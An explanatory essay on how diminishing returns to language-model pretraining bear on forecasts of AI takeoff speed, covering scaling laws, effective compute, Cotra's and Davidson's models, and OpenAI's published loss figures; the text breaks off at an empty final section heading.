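# What diminishing returns to pretraining mean for models of AI takeoff speed

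## What pretraining returns are and what takeoff speed means

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that can do a modest share of human work to AI that can do all of it and then surpasses people. Many models of how long this will take assume that training with more computing power reliably produces more capable AI. If each extra unit of computing power improves AI less than the one before, progress might become slower or smoother, or it might come to depend on something other than the size of the training run.

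### Pretraining and its loss

Pretraining is the first stage in training a large language model. Greene (2026) describes the steps in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. It receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. Repeating this over a very large body of text and other data produces a base model. Later stages, above all reinforcement learning on tasks, turn the base model into a usable assistant or agent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes these later methods in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as mostly harnessing intelligence that comes from pretraining.

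Researchers track the process with a single number, the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, then gives "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and their average, 2.07, is the loss on this sentence. A better model that gave the same words 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 would have a lower loss, 1.54. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. In this example, perplexity falls from about 7.9 to 4.6, roughly as if the model had gone from choosing among eight equally likely words to choosing among fewer than five.

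The loss also measures compression. With base-2 logarithms, the first model's loss of 2.07 becomes about 3 bits per token, which Greene shows is the least storage the text needs if the reader has the same model to decode it.

The loss has two limits that matter for everything built on it. It leaves out reinforcement learning entirely, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though he also says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It also depends on the text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so a loss of 2.07 at one company and 1.9 at another may not show which model is better. Zvi Mowshowitz makes both objections in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, but still thinks the measure is highly useful.

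### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula relating loss to compute, model size or data. In its simplest form:

L(C) = E + kC^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). E, the floor, is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant k sets the size of the part of the loss that more compute can remove. The exponent a, a small positive number, sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. Researchers fit E, k and a to training runs of different sizes and extrapolate to bigger ones.

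Take made-up but convenient values: a floor of 1.5, a removable part of 1.0 at the starting budget, and an exponent of 0.05.

| Training compute | Loss | Improvement from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2.500 | – |
| 10 units | 2.391 | 0.109 |
| 100 units | 2.294 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 units | 2.208 | 0.086 |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by a little less than the one before. The reduction per unit of compute shrinks much faster, since the first tenfold increase took 9 extra units and the last took 900. Halving the removable part of the loss would take about a million times the starting compute. Under this formula, returns were diminishing even in the years when scaling looked very successful. Loss kept falling at a fair pace in those years because developers kept multiplying their compute.

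### Four things "diminishing returns" can mean

Somebody who says that pretraining has hit diminishing returns may have any of four situations in mind, and they have different consequences for takeoff.

The mildest form of diminishing returns is the ordinary flattening in the table. Takeoff models usually count compute in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so they already account for it, and it gives no reason to change their output. It starts to matter when the next factor of ten becomes hard to pay for or build.

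A second possibility is that results are worse than the scaling law predicts. A lab might use ten times as much compute, expect a loss of 2.391, and get 2.45. It may have run short of good text, made mistakes in the training run, or fitted its curve to small models that were a poor guide to large ones. Each level of capability then requires more compute than the forecaster assumed, and takeoff takes longer unless better algorithms or data make up the difference.

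Loss can also improve as predicted while useful capability does not, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy to predict. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that researchers had considered predictions of task performance unreliable. But they found that, with a fixed ratio of training tokens to model parameters, a simple power law in the training budget described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. This finding may not extend to real jobs, where tasks are much less tidy than on benchmarks.

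Capability can also rise with little change in pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In such cases, the size of the pretraining run is no longer a good guide to takeoff, and forecasters have to model whatever else is raising capability.

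Finally, labs may fail to scale up pretraining, or choose not to, even though larger training runs would still improve models as expected. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, calls it basically common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before March 2026. This is the only version that could make later progress faster, because chips and research ideas accumulate during the delay, and a lab that fixes its problem can use them all at once.

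Outsiders usually lack the data to tell these situations apart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss on OpenAI's published record fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then began to fall faster. The slow decline could have occurred because a scaling law had stopped holding or because the company had hardly increased its compute. The record plots loss against date, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Raschka reads it as showing that pretraining never plateaued, but would still like to see loss plotted against training compute.

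### Effective compute

Developers also get lower loss from the same hardware by improving their methods. Forecasters combine both kinds of progress into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a reference year.

3 times the training compute × algorithms twice as efficient  
= 6 times the effective compute

The "twice as efficient" in the first line is a compute multiplier, the factor by which an improvement reduces the compute needed for equal performance. Tom Davidson used the same accounting in his 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He further split the hardware side into operations per dollar and dollars spent, so that the growth rates of software, hardware and spending can be added together.

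How fast the software part grows is uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, a multiplier of about 2.8 a year. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or a yearly multiplier between about 1.5 and 64. Epoch AI's web summary of the research, which has the same title, gives the same central estimate with a narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Forecasts have often used the 8-month figure despite this uncertainty.

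Multiplying software gains by hardware gains is a simplification. Part of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats the phrase as a bit of a misnomer. A bigger problem is that some improvements save more compute at larger scale. Most of the progress measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) came from one such change, the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. If a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 in a small training run and a factor of 10 in a large one, the software gain depends on the amount of hardware, and a lab that stops scaling also loses some of the benefit of its own research.

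Effective compute is also a measure of input, and there are only rough estimates of how much a tenfold increase improves ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers an openly speculative guess that, for AI already near the level of top human experts, it would allow three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and better by about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of human professionals. The guess is based partly on GPT-4, which beat GPT-3.5 by around one standard deviation on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. These gains would have to be smaller for flatter returns to mean less capability per tenfold increase.

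### Definitions of takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from one specified level of capability or impact to a much higher one. Forecasters disagree about which levels to use, and a lot of their apparent disagreement about speed is really about the starting level.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies AI takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

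Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. So even in a slow takeoff, the world economy would grow faster than it ever has on record, though people would have a few years of warning before output doubled in a single year.

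*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects to this test because AI can improve steadily for a long time before the improvement shows up in economic output. If an economy produces 100 units without AI, and an AI sector starts at 0.1 units and grows tenfold every year, total output in successive years is 100.1, 101, 110, 200 and 1,100. Christiano's test would class this as fast because the economy went from nearly flat to doubling in a year with no four-year doubling in between, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

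Davidson avoids the problem by measuring capability. His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year, whether or not they have done so. The effective-compute gap is the factor by which effective compute must increase between the two milestones, and the time to cross it is roughly its size divided by how fast effective compute grows. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% too low, because a single success such as self-driving cars might reach it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then.

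The choice of tasks matters as much as the percentages that mark the start and end of takeoff. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) gives about a 25% chance that takeoff takes less than a year and a 50% chance that it takes less than three, for tasks in the whole economy. When he counted from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research and development instead, the same beliefs gave about 10% and 30%. The odds differ because he expected AI to automate its own field early. By the time it could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, it would already be doing much more than a fifth of AI research, and progress would be quick from there.

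Newer definitions measure takeoff from the point when AI research is automated. Redwood Research's post sets that point where removing all but five or ten of the humans would slow AI research by less than 5%, and estimates how much progress follows in the first year. Its median estimate is six orders of magnitude of effective compute, or about five years of progress at the earlier pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also states its results in years of AI progress, counting one year for each tenfold gain in effective compute. Converting either measure into capability requires the exchange rate discussed above. If a tenfold gain adds less capability than it used to, "five years of progress" also adds less.

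### Speed and continuity

A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no spot on its face is much higher than the spot a millimetre away. In the same post, Davidson put about a 15% chance on takeoff lasting under a year even if progress stayed continuous throughout. This would only require spending, chips and algorithms to improve quickly together, with AI doing a growing share of the work.

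"Slow takeoff" is a misleading name for the continuous case for another reason. If early AI speeds up research a little and later AI speeds it up more, capability before the breakthrough is higher than in a world where nothing happens until one sudden breakthrough.

Davidson uses AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity, which is more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in a single jump. If a capability score had been rising by 5 points a year, only a jump of more than 50 points would qualify. If a lab made up two lost years of scaling in one release, the jump would be conspicuous on a chart but well below this threshold.

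## Takeoff models built on training compute, 2020–2023

The best-known takeoff model of this period grew out of a forecast of when someone could afford to train a transformative AI.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when AI would have an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* estimated how many operations it would take to train a system capable of this with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford that many.

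For the first half of the question, she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing it. Epoch AI's visual guide to her framework lists six "biological anchors", which differ in what they count as producing it. The lowest has a median of about 10^28 FLOP and covers what one brain computes between birth and age 32. The highest, at about 10^41, covers all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons evolved.

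Cotra put only 15% of her weight on those two and 65% on three anchors in between. These estimate training compute from how much data a neural network would need if it computed about as much per second as a brain. Their medians are about 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP. They differ because they assume different horizon lengths. Horizon length is roughly how much a model must process before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. A research project may take months to show this, so each lesson from it requires far more computing than a lesson from predicting a word, where the result is known almost at once.

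For the second half, Cotra extrapolated trends in algorithms, the price of computing and developers' budgets. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she restated the result as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. A later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that her bet on scaling held up very well but that the 2050 median no longer looks plausible.

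Cotra's framework has only one threshold, and AI has no effect in it until someone crosses that threshold. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full-length version of Tom Davidson's study, turns the framework into a crude takeoff model by adding a second, lower threshold and keeping her growth rates. Effective compute grows by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.26 later, so a 10,000-fold gap between the two thresholds would take 11 to 15 years to cross.

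### Davidson's loop

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept Cotra's training requirement but replaced her steady trends with a loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and presents the result in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core is three production functions, formulas that calculate output from labour, equipment and computing. One covers goods and services, another chip research, and the third AI software research. The simulation advances in small time steps and runs through the loop once in each.

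The loop starts with investment, which grows at roughly its recent pace until AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. At that point governments and investors "wake up" to what AI could be worth, and spending accelerates. World spending on computing then doubles about every three years, while the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. That tripling drives many of the fastest takeoffs in the model. It gives a developer a one-time increase in training compute, by a factor of 10 or more, without anyone making extra chips.

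Research budgets also grow. From historical data, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced about five doublings of computing per dollar, and that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. The software figure is an early estimate of what later models call r. In the simplest of these models, software progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips only if r exceeds 1.

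All of this raises the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines how many tasks AI can perform. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks when that run reaches the equivalent of 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and 100% at 10^36. The code places 50% at about 10^33.7, three-sevenths of the way between those two thresholds on a logarithmic scale, and interpolates linearly between the three points on that scale.

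Automation then raises output. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people move to the other half, and each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. Total output doubles if AI also doubles the work done on its own tasks. AI will probably do more than that, because developers can run many copies, but extra work on the automated tasks has diminishing returns while the human tasks limit total output. Davidson's best guess about this bottleneck implies that automation multiplies output by between 1/(1−f) and 1/(1−f)^3, where f is the share of tasks AI has automated.

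| Share automated | Lowest multiplier | Highest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

The same reasoning applies to research, which creates a feedback loop. Faster research improves chips and algorithms, and a richer economy pays for larger training runs. Both raise effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. In the model, AI also automates research earlier than the wider economy, and might already do 40% of research tasks by the time it could do 20% of the economy's.

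Limited equipment slows the loop, because neither people nor AI can do the work of a machine tool, and software researchers need computing power for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would make hardware research about 100 times faster but raise GDP only about sixfold.

Davidson's headline estimate of three years came from a series of estimates. With a 10,000-fold gap and no help from AI, simple arithmetic gave about eight years, and the full model, which includes more delays, gave about 12. Letting AI automate research and production reduced the full model's estimate to about five years. He then ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs and got a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

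The median fell below five years for two reasons. Some runs allowed AI research to be much easier to automate than other work. He also redrew inputs that implied AI could already do a noticeable share of the economy's work, which lowered the typical gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. A version on the model's website gives a median of 3.6 years, so a difference of several months between published figures means little.

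### Where the 10,000-fold gap comes from

Davidson couldn't measure the effective-compute gap because no AI of the time could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Instead, he used eight kinds of indirect evidence, each weighted from 1 to 5. The estimates below are in orders of magnitude, so 4 means a factor of 10,000.

| Evidence | What it suggests about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
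| Differences between kinds of task | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Limits of existing AI | The 20% point cannot be very close | 3 |
| Progress within one kind of task | About 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2 |

Davidson's estimate from differences between tasks started with the forecaster Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of GPT models' scores on language benchmarks. In these, the easiest benchmark passed 90% with four or five orders of magnitude less compute than the hardest. Davidson lowered this gap to three orders of magnitude because the newer Chinchilla scaling law, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, made each increase in compute more useful. He then added two because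 jobs in the economy vary much more than benchmarks do. His estimate of the gap therefore already depended on the returns to pretraining.

The brain-size argument is less convincing. Davidson estimated from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 such steps, or roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If a model ten times larger takes 100 times the compute to train, the gap between those IQs corresponds to two orders of magnitude of training compute. Davidson himself noted the obvious problem that calculators easily multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head.

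A reviewer of the draft pressed this objection much harder in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. AI had already passed the whole human range in some fields while barely entering it in others, so the compute needed to go from a weak Go player to a champion is weak evidence of the compute needed to go from the easiest paid work to the hardest. The reviewer argued that the brain and benchmark comparisons give minimum values for the gap, so if one argument gives a minimum of two orders of magnitude and another gives five, the gap is at least five. Davidson had averaged the values instead.

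The reviewer seems right about the averaging. Davidson's best answer is the argument about partial automation, which he gave one of the highest weights. An AI might be able to write a good presentation, for example, but only from a plan in a special format. A company would gain little from it until AI could do the planning as well. If a lot of work is like this, businesses would find it worthwhile to automate 20% of tasks only shortly before AI could do all of them. The gap that matters for his definition could then be smaller than the gap in raw ability. This is plausible, but nobody had estimated the size of this effect, and Davidson's range for the gap ran from one order of magnitude to eight. At half an order of magnitude a year, crossing the gap would take two to 16 years, not counting any speedup from AI itself.

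### What a flatter scaling law does to the gap

Davidson expressed his thresholds in effective compute, so his model has no separate parameter for the returns to pretraining. Worse returns are represented by changing the thresholds. The following illustration uses round numbers and assumes that AI reaches each threshold at a fixed pretraining loss, which is a simplification because later training also affects ability.

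In the scaling law L(C) = E + kC^(−a), the part of the loss that compute can remove is R = kC^(−a). Write R₂₀ for its value when AI can automate 20% of tasks and R₁₀₀ for its value at 100%. Solving for compute at each point and dividing gives

gap = C₁₀₀ / C₂₀ = (R₂₀ / R₁₀₀)^(1/a)

The constants E and k have dropped out, and the compute gap is sensitive to the exponent a because it appears as 1/a. With a = 0.05, a 10,000-fold gap corresponds to a ratio of about 1.58 between the starting and final losses, each measured above the floor. If the floor is 1.5, the loss might have to fall from 2.00 to about 1.82. With a = 0.04, the same fall takes 100,000 times the compute.

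If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year, which is close to Davidson's average without AI help, the original gap takes eight years to cross and the wider one takes ten.

Suppose that when AI can do a share f of the work, effective compute grows 1/(1−f) times as fast as it would without AI's help, the lowest multiplier in Davidson's range. Progress is then 1.25 times as fast when AI can do 20% of the work, 2.5 times at 60% and ten times at 90%. If f rises evenly with each order of magnitude of effective compute, going from 20% to 100% takes 40% of the time it would take without AI's help.

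| | a = 0.05 | a = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective-compute gap | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |
| Years without AI help | 8 | 10 |
| Years with AI help | 3.2 | 4 |

Davidson's simulations gave a similar speed-up of about 2.5 times, although his model also includes bottlenecks and research that gets harder over time. Feedback shortens the delay caused by the flatter scaling law from two years to ten months, but takeoff is 25% longer with or without it. His full model behaves similarly. When the 20% threshold stays at 10^32 FLOP and full automation moves from 10^36 to 10^39, the gap becomes 75% wider in orders of magnitude and takeoff lengthens from about five years to about 8.6.

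The delay also depends on where in the gap returns get worse. In the illustration, one extra order of magnitude takes two years of unaided work. With AI's help, it takes about 1.6 years if developers have to find it at the 20% point, and about ten weeks if they have to find it when AI already does 90% of the work. A pretraining slowdown early in takeoff would therefore cause a much longer delay than an equally large one near the end.

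A slowdown before the 20% point mainly delays the start of takeoff. Suppose that point is three orders of magnitude away when a is 0.05. If a is instead 0.04 until AI reaches the 20% point and then recovers, the distance becomes 3.75 orders of magnitude and takeoff starts a year and a half late. Takeoff itself still lasts eight years without AI help. The delay may also affect takeoff indirectly, because developers could use the extra time to move more of the world's chips into their largest training runs, leaving less room to do so during takeoff. Davidson's full report puts that room at one to three orders of magnitude if AI reaches the 20% point before 2030 and one to two if it gets there later.

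If the exponent falls and stays down, takeoff starts later and also takes longer.

The extra compute doesn't all have to come from training. Davidson noted that having a model generate 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best had improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought letting models think longer might reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, enough to cover the factor of ten in the illustration. The draft takeoff model had this trade-off switched off. The reviewer wanted it on because the results were so sensitive to it and developers would almost certainly use it.

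### Counterintuitive results and other objections

In Davidson's model, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner. This result confused people from the start. The reviewer complained that it kept coming up and asked Davidson to flag it each time.

If full automation always takes 10^36 FLOP, a wider gap means that AI reaches 20% automation with less compute. Partial automation then starts earlier and has more years to speed up research, so full automation also arrives sooner. Conversely, Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years.

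Flatter returns between the thresholds widen the gap by moving the threshold for full automation further away. Partial automation has more time to speed up progress, so the extra distance takes less time to cover than it would at the human pace, but full automation still comes later than it would with steeper returns. Davidson's result therefore doesn't imply that disappointing pretraining brings full automation closer.

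A more serious problem is that the code's interpolation ties the thresholds below 20% to the width of the gap, so making the hardest tasks harder also makes the easiest ones easier.

| Share of tasks | Full automation at 10^36 FLOP | Full automation at 10^39 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

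The compute needed for 6% automation, the point at which investors wake up, falls about tenfold between the two columns, even though nothing about the easy tasks has changed. Investors wake up about two and a half years earlier.

This rule is reasonable if tasks in general vary widely in difficulty. If the tasks above the 20% mark differ greatly in difficulty, those below it probably do too, so the easiest ones should be automated early. But a scaling law that flattens only at large scale gives no reason for easy tasks to need less compute. Rewriting the rule so that the early thresholds stay fixed and the 50% mark is closer to full automation gives a takeoff of about 11 years in the second column, instead of 8.6. The original code may therefore give too short a takeoff when used to study a late slowdown in pretraining.

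A related objection is that the model's inputs may not vary independently. Disappointing training runs could both widen the gap and scare off investors, but changing the gap in the model leaves investment plans unchanged. Davidson partly addressed this in his 10,000 runs of the model, where a high training requirement tends to come with slower growth in investment, but he still set the growth rates by hand. GATE, a 2025 model, ties investment more closely to the money that automation earns, as Greenblatt noted in *Comments from Ryan*.

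The reviewer also objected that the model treats better software as a constant multiplier on compute, although the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. In one set of experiments, the reducible part of the loss fell with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers. If training runs grew from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, a constant multiplier would understate the Transformer's advantage about 150-fold. Another architecture with this kind of advantage could more than offset the flattening in the illustration, but nobody can predict when one will be discovered. The reviewer thought such an advance might bring full automation within the decade, but that without one, takeoff would be slower than Davidson expected.

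The model leaves out data altogether, as Davidson acknowledged. If developers run out of good text, the simulation continues as though more compute could replace it. He thought this could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers could find or create more data.

Finally, the reviewer asked for a check against real data, such as starting the model in 2012 and testing its predictions for the next ten years. Estimates of growth in effective compute soon made one check possible. The model's original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year before the wake-up, but common estimates put the growth at about 12-fold a year by early 2025. At that rate, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.7 years and a 100,000-fold gap in 4.6 years, without any help from AI.

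## What slowed down in pretraining between 2023 and 2025

Effective compute may have been growing quickly by early 2025, but the press had been reporting for months on pretraining runs that disappointed the companies paying for them. Outsiders could not check those reports until late 2026, when OpenAI published its loss figures.

### The reports of 2024 and GPT-4.5

On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Four days later, Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic was behind schedule with its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that month that the results of scaling pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,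 replied on X that "there is no wall".

In December, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that chips and computing clusters keep improving but the supply of training data doesn't keep growing, because there is only one internet. He compared its text to a fossil fuel. He was forecasting that data would run out, and he offered no measurement of a scaling law failing.

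OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and described it as its largest model so far. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher with early access, put its pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. He found it a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI's benchmarks showed a clearer improvement. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% and GPT-4o 53.6%. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier, scored 79.7%. In competition mathematics, o3-mini scored 87.3% and GPT-4.5 36.7%.

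GPT-4.5 was also very expensive for developers, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. In April OpenAI announced that it would stop selling the model to developers in July, because the newer GPT-4.1 performed similarly at a much lower price. In August, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 and four other models as the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI advertised GPT-5's built-in reasoning and said that it outperformed o3 with 50 to 80% fewer output tokens. It did not claim a larger pretraining run, and Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

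### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders could not tell from any of this whether the bigger run had failed to lower the loss or had lowered it without impressing anyone. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published figures that help answer that question. They give the log-perplexity of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Every model predicts the same text, and because the code is private, training data from the web should not contain copies of it.

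METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, fitted two connected straight lines to the points. The first shows a slow decline of about 0.022 a year, which Cotra and Denain date from 2022 to a breakpoint in February 2026. At that rate, perplexity falls by about 2% a year, or about 6% over the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

The straight line obscures the most informative point, GPT-4.5. In his discussion of the chart on Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but he puts GPT-4.5 level with GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. This implies that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew within months, had a better base than the models that replaced it in 2025. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size.

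Whether 0.022 a year is slow depends on how much loss was left to remove. Take the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, and suppose that effective compute grew 12-fold a year, the common estimate for early 2025. Loss should then fall each year by about 12% of its removable part:

1 − 12^(−0.05) ≈ 0.12

A fall of 0.022 fits this law if the removable part was only about 0.19, which isn't absurd, since code is repetitive and easy to predict. But Cotra and Denain's second line, after the breakpoint, falls by 0.156 a year, which would remove most of that 0.19 in twelve months. So the removable part was probably larger, and the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models probably grew much more slowly than 12-fold a year before 2026, unless the scaling law itself changed.

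### Problems with the measure

OpenAI used one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to another from GPT-4o onwards, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for the switch. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.500 per token, for a total of 500. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 0.526 per token and looks worse. That difference is bigger than a year's decline at METR's rate, so an uncorrected switch could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not explain why loss barely moved between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, though, because they use the same tokenizer.

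OpenAI also admits that its held-out sample is small. A small sample may contain too much of one kind of code, which would favour any model that is good at it. But most of the sampling error would affect every model equally, shifting all the results up or down without changing the shape of the trend.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI had measured loss only on code, which developers have emphasized more in recent training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested whether this matters using 19 open-weight reasoning models. He measured each base model's loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. He then used the loss and the release date to predict each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. His main result hardly changed whichever kind of text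 he used.

This is only partly reassuring for OpenAI's series, which depends on one dataset. Each of Ivanov's three mixes combined three datasets, and losses on single datasets didn't always agree as closely. Up to 2025, though, the bias Ord describes would make the slowdown look too mild. The loss on code hardly fell, even though extra code in training should have lowered it.

Ord has also suggested that the shape of the whole chart might be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this possible but doubtful. The flat stretch is unlikely to be purely an artefact, because it agrees with what journalists had been reporting about OpenAI since 2024, but the exact slope is much less reliable.

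### Whether the scaling law bent

More compute still improved prediction in GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest training run, where any failure of the scaling law at large scale should have been clearest. GPT-4.5 reached a loss that the company's smaller models did not match until 2026.

GPT-4.5's extra compute may have reduced loss less than expected. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute should eliminate about 11% of the removable loss. If GPT-4.5 eliminated only 6% with that increase, the exponent over that stretch was about 0.027, and each further reduction in loss would take far more compute than forecasters had assumed. Calculating the actual exponent requires the loss floor and the compute for each model, and OpenAI has published neither. The plot against training compute that Raschka asked for would show whether returns fell short.

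Other companies' results are the best substitute. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, wrote that the pretraining gain over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. Google had an obvious interest in that claim and published no loss curve. Anthropic did publish one, in Kaplan's post of December 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, relays a comparison by METR in which Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

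The companies measured loss on different data, so these curves don't show how much better Anthropic did. But all three use similar methods, so a general change in the returns to compute should have slowed them all at about the same scale. A modest bend in the trend is still possible, because better algorithms could have hidden it at Google and Anthropic.

### Whether data ran short

Sutskever's explanation leads to a similar prediction, since developers draw on much the same public web. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that language models would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. A general shortage in 2024 would have been earlier than that estimate, though high-quality text could run out before text overall.

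Google's gains are weak evidence against a shortage of training data because Google owns YouTube and has a huge library of scanned books. Anthropic has nothing like YouTube, so its falling loss is stronger evidence. Court records from 2025 show that Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, which suggests that a developer short of text could buy more.

OpenAI's own record is a poor test of this explanation because it covers only code. A lab could run short of good prose or scientific writing while its models' predictions of code stayed the same or improved. A shortage may well have made OpenAI's larger runs less productive, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2 had a worse base than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had trained earlier and presumably with no more data available.

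### Whether OpenAI stopped scaling

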